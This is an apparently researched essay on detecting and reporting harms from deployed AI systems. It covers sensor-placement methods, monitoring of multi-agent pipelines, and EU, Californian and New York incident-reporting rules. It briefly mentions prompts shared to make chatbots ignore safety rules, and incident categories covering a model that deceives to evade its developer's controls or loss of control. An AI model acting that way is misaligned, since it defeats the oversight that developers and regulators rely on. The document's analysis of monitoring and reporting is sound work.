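When the limit was on the number of blogs, the method favoured large blogs with thousands of posts a year, but when it was on the number of posts to read, the method favoured many small ones. When Leskovec and colleagues chose blogs using earlier data and tested them on later data, the small ones performed worse than expected, because some had been early on a few big stories by chance. A developer that chose sensors based on a few past incidents could make the same mistake.

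The experiments did not test the sensors by contaminating a real water supply. *Sensor placement for fault location identification in water networks* (2015) notes that most earlier work used hypothetical events and assumed that sensors detect every contaminant. The results show that the greedy rule solves the stated problem well, but not whether the scenarios resemble what will happen.

### An invented example for an AI system

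Suppose a developer lists 100 equally likely ways its system could do harm and estimates which ones each of three kinds of sensor would catch.

| Sensor | Scenarios it catches | Of these, already caught by the logs | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer logs | 50 | | |
| User complaints | 45 | 40 | 5 |
| Outcome register | 30 | 5 | 25 |

The greedy rule picks the logs first and then the register, which together catch 75 scenarios, although the register catches the fewest of the three sensors by itself. A developer that ranked sensors by their individual totals would add complaints to the logs instead, and catch 55.

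For two sensors, the general guarantee is 75% of the best reward, since (1 − 1/2)^2 leaves a gap of at most 25%. The check on finished plans gives a tighter bound. The logs and the register catch 75 scenarios, and complaints, the only sensor left, can add at most five, so no pair could catch more than 80. The logs and the register are therefore at least 94% as good as the best pair. They are in fact the best pair, because complaints and the register can't catch more than 75.

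Delay can change the order in which sensors are chosen. Suppose each harm does equal damage every week for 20 weeks, and that action stops it after one week if the logs detect it, four weeks if complaints do and 16 weeks if the register does. The logs prevent 95% of the damage in the scenarios they catch, complaints 80% and the register 20%. Because the logs are fastest, adding either of the other sensors to them helps only in scenarios the logs miss.

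| After installing the logs | Complaints | Register |
|---|---|---|
| New scenarios | 5 | 25 |
| Damage prevented in each | 80% | 20% |
| Added reward | 4 | 5 |
| Cost | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Added reward per $100,000 | 4 | 1.25 |

The register is still slightly ahead before costs. If it took 18 weeks instead of 16, its added reward would fall to 2.5, below that of complaints. Once costs are included, complaints are clearly the better choice even at 16 weeks.

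The best purchase still depends on the total budget. If the logs cost $100,000 and the developer has $500,000, choosing by gain per dollar leads it to buy the logs and complaints, for a reward of 51.5. The remaining $300,000 is not enough for the register. The logs and the register together would have used the whole budget and given a reward of 52.5. The difference is small here, but the possibility of such losses is why Leskovec and colleagues also run the version that ignores costs.

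In these numbers, every harm has the same weight. If the 25 scenarios that only the register catches were deaths and the rest were minor losses, the register would be worth buying despite its cost and delay. The calculation can weight harms by severity, but somebody has to choose the weights.

The example also assumes that a sensor which records a harm always leads to action. OpenAI's alert in June 2026 did not, because staff saw no reason to stop the test. If, in the simple count without delays or costs, the logs led to action only 40% of the time while the other two sensors always did, complaints would add their five new scenarios plus 60% of the 40 shared ones, or 29. The register would add 25 plus 60% of five, or 28. A sensor that mostly duplicates the logs is therefore a good backup if people ignore the logs, though a poor purchase if the logs reliably lead to action.

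### Watching the friends of randomly chosen students

The greedy rule requires information about how harm travels, which is often unavailable when the network consists of people. Christakis and Fowler (2010), in *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, used a method that does not need it. They chose 319 Harvard undergraduates at random, asked each to name two or three friends, and recruited 425 of the people named. They then followed both groups through the influenza outbreak of autumn 2009.

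The outbreak ran 13.9 days earlier among the friends than in the random group (95% confidence interval 9.9 to 16.6), based on diagnoses at the university's health service. Christakis and Fowler also repeated the analysis for each day using only the data available by then. The friends' lead became statistically significant on day 16, which was 46 days before the estimated peak of diagnoses.

The method works because people with many friends are more likely to be named. If the average number of friends is μ and the variance is σ², a randomly chosen person's friends have on average μ + σ²/μ friends themselves. Suppose 90 people have five friends each and ten people have 50. The average is 9.5 and the variance about 182, so a randomly chosen person's friends have about 28.7 friends, three times the overall average. People with more contacts tend to catch an infection sooner.

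Asking students how popular they were did not work nearly as well. Those who considered themselves popular were not diagnosed with flu significantly earlier than others, so it seems to matter that somebody else names them.

The two-week figure deserves some caution. Only about 8% of the 744 students, roughly 60 people, had a diagnosis. When students reported their own symptoms, 32% had flu and the friends' lead was only 3.2 days. This may be because the friends went to the health service sooner when they were ill, although adjusting for sex, year of study, sport and vaccination did not remove the lead. Testing every day at the usual 5% level also raises the risk of a false alarm, the same problem that led vaccine researchers to use sequential tests.

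Garcia-Herranz, Moro and colleagues (2014) later tested the idea on a much larger scale, using Twitter. In *Using Friends as Sensors to Detect Global-Scale Contagious Outbreaks*, they found that a group of friends picked up new hashtags about a week before a random group of the same size.

Some AI harms could spread in this way. Users pass on prompts that make a chatbot ignore its safety rules, and may pass on a false belief or a dangerous diet that a chatbot suggested. Programmers copy insecure code from one project to another. A monitoring team could choose projects at random, trace their code to its sources and examine those, since any copied flaw must have been in the source first.

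The method offers no such advantage when a harm reaches each person independently. OpenAI's sycophantic update reached ChatGPT's users within about two days, regardless of who their friends were. Similarly, one missed case of sepsis doesn't cause another, and a wrongful fraud finding doesn't spread to the claimant's neighbours.

Following both groups may help to identify an unknown cause. Christakis and Fowler suggest that the gap between the two curves is evidence of spread from person to person, while the random group shows the general trend. If both groups of chatbot users deteriorated in the same week, a model update would be a more likely cause than a belief passing between them. But well-connected people may also use chatbots more, so they could be harmed earlier without any spread. Researchers would have to compare friends and random users with similar amounts of use.

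### Harms that are not on the list

The most serious objection to the greedy rule is that it needs a list of scenarios, and the worst harms may not be on it. Its guarantee applies only to the best reward for the listed scenarios. If these account for half of the harm that later occurs, a placement that catches all of them may still miss the other half. Probably nobody at OpenAI had listed a man who replaces table salt with bromide, and Waymo's engineers probably hadn't listed a car that drives past a school bus to get out of its way.

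Sensors that record outcomes regardless of cause are less exposed to this problem. Nobody had set up Austin's bus cameras or the hospital's blood test to look for AI failures, but each produced evidence of one. Judging such sensors against a short list of familiar failures will undervalue them, because much of their benefit comes from detecting failures that aren't on the list.

One reply is to plan for the worst case instead of the average. A sensible version limits how late the latest detections are. *Risk Aware Optimization of Water Sensor Placement* (2021) looks for sensor sites with a low average detection time and little variation between contamination events. A plan that detects most events immediately but a few very late therefore scores worse than it would on the average alone.

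A strict worst-case objective is harder to handle. Suppose logs catch only cyberattacks and a hospital register catches only medical harm, and the developer scores a plan by its worse result of the two. Either sensor alone scores zero, but both together score well. The second sensor adds more than the first, which is the opposite of diminishing returns, and the greedy rule has no basis for choosing which to add first. Itkin likewise finds that his guarantee fails for a worst-case objective. The calculation also considers only the cases on the list, so it can miss a worse one.

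Random sampling depends less on anyone imagining the harm in advance. By the rule of three, a developer that follows 300 randomly chosen users has about a 95% chance of including at least one person affected by a harm that reaches 1% of users. For the same chance with a harm that reaches one user in 10,000, it would need to follow about 30,000. Somebody must also recognise the harm, so the developer would have to ask users broad questions about their health, money and relationships.

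The choice of sites to monitor can change over time. *Wiggins* (2015) studies networks such as the Web, where an observer can check almost any site with about the same effort but cannot check them all at once. It calculates how often to check each site, so none has to go permanently unmonitored. A health regulator could similarly audit a changing selection of clinics.

Sampling can also make up for an incomplete map. In *Social Sensor Placement in Large Scale Networks*, Zhao, Lui and colleagues (2013) sample a social network and choose sensors only from that sample. A random sample of 300 sites will probably include at least one of the top 1%.

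Random placement may duplicate some sensors and leave large gaps elsewhere. *Source Detection in Complex Networks* (2026), a survey of methods for finding where something began to spread, recommends comparing other plans with many random placements under the same budget, since a single random placement may do unusually well or badly.

A third reply is to reserve part of the budget for things that might find harms outside the list, such as an open complaint desk or staff who investigate strange cases. The developer would lose little known coverage by doing this, because returns diminish. If sites cost the same, each greedy choice gains no more than the one before, so the last fifth of the sites contribute at most a fifth of the reward and usually much less. In the example with three sensors, the third adds at most five scenarios to the 75 already covered. The size of the reserve is a matter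 of judgement, because nobody can calculate the probability of harms they haven't thought of.

### Recent uses inside AI systems

Researchers have begun to apply sensor placement to teams of AI agents. One agent may search the web, another write code and a third assemble the answer, so an early mistake can pass through several stages. In *AgentSoV*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) borrow a model from manufacturing that describes how a fault at one stage affects the measurements at later ones. They use it to choose the stages whose outputs best distinguish between sources of failure.

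On Magentic-One, in which a central agent directs the others, monitoring 10% of the stages was as good at identifying faults as monitoring all of them, and it saves money. On BFCL, a set of tasks in which a model uses software tools one after another, monitoring more stages worked better. Even with full monitoring, the method found the exact faulty step in only 39.3% of the Magentic-One cases and 37.5% of the BFCL ones.

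Zhang and colleagues also found that ignoring the outputs of certain agents improved diagnosis on a third set of tasks. An extra sensor can never reduce the reward in the mathematics above, but in practice its readings can obscure the signs of a fault, just as frequent false alarms can distract hospital staff.

Other studies place checks that correct errors rather than sensors that report them. *Sherlock* (2025) describes a system that uses data on where errors have occurred to decide which steps in a chain of AI tasks to verify. The system gave more accurate final answers than random or evenly spaced checks with the same budget. Itkin studies where to put a few expensive, reliable models among many cheap ones. On a simulated network, choosing positions by gain per dollar reduced errors more than choosing the best-connected positions or random ones.

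Itkin also asks whether to buy a few strong correctors or many medium ones. In his model, many medium correctors work better if quality rises more and more slowly with cost, and a single strong one works better if quality rises sharply enough at higher prices. In tests on language models of different sizes, quality followed the first pattern for checking facts and mathematics and the second for tracing what a program does. A monitoring team might face a similar choice between one expert review board and several basic complaint desks, but his results concern agents that influence one another's answers and don't settle that choice.

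Intuitions about spacing can also be wrong. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) considers AI control of mobile phone networks when an attacker can falsify some of the measurements. The aim is to protect as few measurements as possible while still detecting every dangerous change. In one ring-shaped network, protecting two neighbouring measurements worked better than protecting two far apart. The greedy rule found the smallest possible set in all five configurations tested, although all five were small enough for the researchers to check every alternative.

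All four studies place checks inside a technical system whose operator can, in principle, measure every part. But hospital registers and school bus cameras belong to other organisations, and the AI developer may not know what they would detect or how much that would overlap with its own logs. To estimate the overlap, organisations would have to compare past incidents, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did in July 2026.

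That comparison also shows that a reward for detection alone ignores attribution. Once Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, OpenAI's record of the same events would not have increased the number of scenarios detected, but the investigators needed both records to establish whose agents were responsible. *Source Detection in Complex Networks* adds that sensors provide different evidence when they record times than when they record only who was eventually affected. A developer that wants to attribute harms as well as detect them should therefore pay for accurate clocks and some overlap between sensors.

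## Where the law puts the duty to monitor and report

Hospitals, school districts and other outside organisations rarely have their own reason to collect evidence about a developer's AI system, and the developer may prefer not to receive it. A law can require either party to keep records, look for harm or report it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the most detailed duties of this kind.

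Most of these duties concern high-risk systems. Such systems include those for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and decisions about public benefits, and AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The provider is the organisation that develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

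| Article | Who must act | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system in use, pass on serious incidents, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
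| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, following a written plan | August 2026, but disputable |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the national authority | August 2026, but disputable |
| 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Track, document and report serious incidents | August 2025 |

### From the log to the report

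An Article 12 log records what happens in the system, but the harm may occur far from it. A recruitment system's log could contain an applicant's score, but it wouldn't show whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well. The provider depends on its post-market monitoring under Article 72 for that information, and this monitoring can draw on data from deployers and other sources. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify how providers should analyse these data.

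A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider first, and then the distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes over the duty to report.

An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 73, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the maximum delay as two days for critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days otherwise. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

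These limits run from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, so they shorten only the last part of the detection delay. A provider that took three years to notice a harm and ten days to report it would have met the deadline, although it might have broken Article 72 by failing to monitor for the harm.

Medical devices have their own reporting rules, so for them Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. A sepsis model that missed patients would mainly be a matter for device regulators.

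### What the 2026 Omnibus postponed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The amended Article 113 postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules on logging and deployers. These sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those in Annex I.

Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which the postponement doesn't mention. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* therefore treats both as applicable since 2 August 2026. But they bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed. So a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system until December 2027, and a regulator could reply that legislators would have included Chapter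 IX in the postponement if they had wanted to delay it.

Whichever reading prevails, few reports seem likely before then, because deployers don't yet have to keep logs or tell providers what went wrong.

The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the full high-risk regime. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must instead write the monitoring and reporting duties into the machinery rules.

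The Commission was due to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), and the consultation on both closed on 7 November (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, 2025). Sidhu and colleagues still described the templates as drafts in 2026. They note that the template has entries for an incident's start and end dates but doesn't define them, so "end" could mean the day the provider fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

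### General-purpose models

Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act presumes to pose systemic risk if their training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Omnibus didn't postpone this duty. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* notes that the draft guidance on Article 73 doesn't address the Article 55 duty.

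A voluntary Code of Practice describes how providers can comply. Its Measure 3.5 calls for post-market monitoring by a range of internal and external methods but, like Article 72, doesn't specify how to analyse the results. Mengesha and colleagues add that reports on high-risk systems and on general-purpose models go to different bodies, which have no mandate to combine or publish them. If a fault in a general-purpose model caused harm through a recruitment product, the evidence could end up with two different bodies.

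### A discriminatory benefits model under these rules

The Dutch childcare benefits model, which used applicants' nationality from at least March 2016 to October 2018, shows how the duties might work for a slow harm. Suppose the Act had been fully in force and the tax office had developed the model itself, and was therefore both provider and deployer.

The office would have held the log, and parents would not have had access to it. If the log included each application's nationality field and risk score, an analyst could have compared how often the model selected Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

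The discrimination would probably have met the definition of a serious incident, as a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The parents' financial losses fit the definition less easily, because officials caused many of them by applying the all-or-nothing rule. To recognise the discrimination as reportable, the office would first have had to accept that it was breaking the law, but it denied selecting people by nationality when the data protection authority followed up a tip in 2017.

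The office could have deleted the log after six months, unless another law required it to keep the records longer. Records of selections from March 2016 could have been deleted by September, seven months before the tip. When the authority reached its conclusion in July 2020, even the records of the last selections could have been gone for more than a year.

The six-month minimum is more useful for an ongoing fault. If the authority had demanded the log when it received the tip in April 2017, it could have examined every selection since the previous October. That would probably have been enough to detect discrimination, but not to explain an older decision to the parent it affected.

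If a case like the bromism one happened in Europe, the six-month rule wouldn't apply, because a general chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system. Article 55 sets no minimum period for keeping conversations. Three weeks in hospital would probably count as serious harm to health, but the Act doesn't require the hospital to tell the developer, so the developer may not know there is an incident to report.

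### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
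| What counts | A "critical safety incident" | The same definition, after an amendment |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, as the governor announced on signing the act |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | A new state office, DIGIT |
| Can outsiders report? | Yes, through a public hotline | Matias and Zhang's summary mentions only developers |

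Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury. The second is loss of control of a model, with the same result. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which California defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The fourth is a model using deception to evade its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The fourth kind requires no actual harm, whereas the EU definition does. It is also the only kind that could cover the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, in which nobody was injured.

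These laws would miss most of the harms in the earlier cases. The mental health crises that the New York Times found, even if ChatGPT caused all of them, were separate events over many months and involved no theft of weights or loss of control. A member of the public could call California's hotline about such a crisis, but the crisis would be hard to fit into the law's definition.

Matias and Zhang also object that the RAISE Act identifies frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. A small model that controls a computer without supervision could do more damage than a large one that only answers questions, so they want criteria based on a model's autonomy, its tools and where it is used.

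The EU and California require incident reporting specific to AI, and New York will soon. Mengesha and colleagues wrote that no other jurisdiction had such a requirement as of May 2026, but Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, had also counted China and South Korea the previous November. Part of the disagreement may be about definitions, since the Chinese rule that Wei and Heim describe requires companies to report illegal content, which may not have harmed anyone. Rules for particular industries, such as American crash reporting for automated vehicles, are a separate category.

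### Testing past incidents against the rules

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) looked for signs of these duties in real incidents. The researchers started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database and kept 480 from 2020 to 2026, excluding scams, deliberate misuse and other cases. They then used software to search the reports for keywords related to the EU's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and to NIST's voluntary risk management framework.

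| Evidence in the incident reports | Share |
|---|---|
| Classed as lacking the monitoring that Article 72 requires | 77.1% of 480 incidents |
| No formal report of a serious incident | 82.9% of those the study considered reportable |
| Continuous monitoring, under the NIST framework | 9.4% |
| Recall, suspension or shutdown of the system | 57.5% |
| Too little evidence to judge GDPR compliance | 92.2% of the 219 incidents it covered |

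The first two figures don't measure violations of the Act. Articles 72 and 73 didn't apply to anyone before August 2026, and the researchers applied their EU test to all 480 incidents although they considered the GDPR relevant to only 219. Journalists may also have no reason to mention a company's monitoring plan. The recall figure is more informative because journalists usually mention when a company withdraws a product.

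Mumtaz and colleagues give most weight to the difference between incidents detected by companies' internal monitoring and those detected by outsiders. Of the 24 that internal monitoring detected, 87.5% complied at least partly with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the 456 that outsiders detected. They warn that the first group is small, that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways, and that problems a company finds and fixes quietly rarely reach the database.

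The result is also partly circular. The study used the way an incident was detected as one of its signs of monitoring, so an incident found by internal monitoring was very likely to count as compliant. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of whether monitoring improves the rest of a company's conduct.

### What developers say they monitor

Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers. They counted a practice as present only if a framework described it explicitly, and recorded vague commitments separately.

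| Practice | Developers that explicitly describe it |
|---|---|
| Rewards for reporting security flaws | 8 of 11 |
| Monitoring of users | 7 of 11 |
| Channels for reporting problems | 6 of 11 |
| Monitoring of outputs | 6 of 11 |
| Internal escalation and whistleblowing | 4 of 11 |
| Attribution downstream | 2 of 11 |

The two developers in the last row are Microsoft, which sells tools that let customers monitor their own AI applications, and NVIDIA, which embeds watermarks that identify its models' output. The tools and the watermarks could each help trace an output to a model, but they don't record what happened to the person who received it.

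The researchers caution that these documents don't show everything a company does. For example, they found no mention of user monitoring in Anthropic's framework, although the company uses Clio to enforce its rules. Counts based on public documents may reflect companies' writing as much as their monitoring.

### Who should report

Developers are the obvious candidates for a legal duty to monitor and report, since they can change the model and are few enough to supervise. Mandatory reports can provide most of a regulator's evidence. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in MedWatch, an FDA database of problems with medical products, because the law requires them to. They also cite a study that found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%, possibly because firms became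 more careful.

A deployer often learns of a harm earlier than the developer, because it makes the decision that affects somebody and may see the result. It also knows about local settings and instructions that the developer can't see. Article 26 reflects this. But a deployer that is itself at fault, as the Dutch tax office was, has a reason not to report the harm.

Affected people and those who treat them have less technical knowledge but the most direct evidence. Pesticide monitoring is a precedent, because pesticide harms are similarly scattered. Wei and Heim describe an American network in which farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and government agencies all report harms. Automatic monitoring leaves gaps even inside technology companies. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automatic monitoring reported 38.3%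 of the incidents.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. California's hotline roughly follows this model. The EU gives outsiders a right to complain to an authority about breaches of the Act, but a patient who knows that a chatbot's advice made them ill may not know whether anyone broke the law.

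### Burden, weak reports and legal exposure

Companies may object to the cost, but Bommasani and colleagues reply that a company pays only when something goes wrong, while the government mainly waits for reports to arrive. That makes the system cheap, but it is also why passive surveillance misses so much. Investigating reports also costs money, and they cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents in the United States will cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be far larger.

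Much of the reporting burden comes from duplication. Wei and Heim report that 22 federal agencies had at least 45 requirements to report cyber incidents, some of which overlapped. A common form would help. It would also help to let companies file a short first report and complete it after investigating, as the EU Act does.

Bommasani and colleagues also suggest exempting developers from mandatory reporting if they do enough testing before release and publish a summary of the results. For downstream harms, such testing would be a poor substitute for reporting, because these are the harms it is least likely to find.

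Public reporting could also overwhelm the people who read the reports. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users reported a problem each week, there would be 80,000 reports. Reading them at ten minutes each would take about 330 full-time reviewers. Software could group similar reports so that staff read only a few from each group, but they might then miss a rare and serious case.

Bommasani and colleagues want to limit reporting at first to a tightly defined set of harms and revise the set regularly. This suits mandatory reporting, but a narrow definition favours sudden, obvious injuries. Others want reports of every incident, including near misses, which are far more common than injuries. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and under 1% did major harm.

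A high threshold for mandatory reports and a low one for voluntary reports would keep most of the benefits of both. But thresholds for single incidents work badly when a small harm affects thousands of people. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such a harm, as one incident or many, as an unsolved problem. A regulator could instead require developers to report when the rate of a known harm rises by a set amount. Developers would then have to measure the rate's denominator as well as count the harms.

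Definitions must also be hard to evade. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach notification laws, and companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had taken the encryption key as well. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

Fear of lawsuits may be the hardest objection to answer. In one survey of healthcare staff, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't demand the reports. American aviation offers such protection through a confidential system. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs the system and removes reporters' identities. With some exceptions, the regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

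But when American railways copied the system, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because the developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information.

Secrecy can also hurt the people harmed, who may not know that an AI system played any part. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for learning from incidents and for holding companies to account. Near misses could be reported confidentially to a body like NASA, since they have no victims to keep in the dark, while deaths and serious injuries would be reported to a regulator that could act on them. Companies that expected their reports of deaths and injuries to reach a court might still keep fewer records to protect themselves. Article 26 would require a deployer to keep its logs for six months, but not to write down what its staff suspected.
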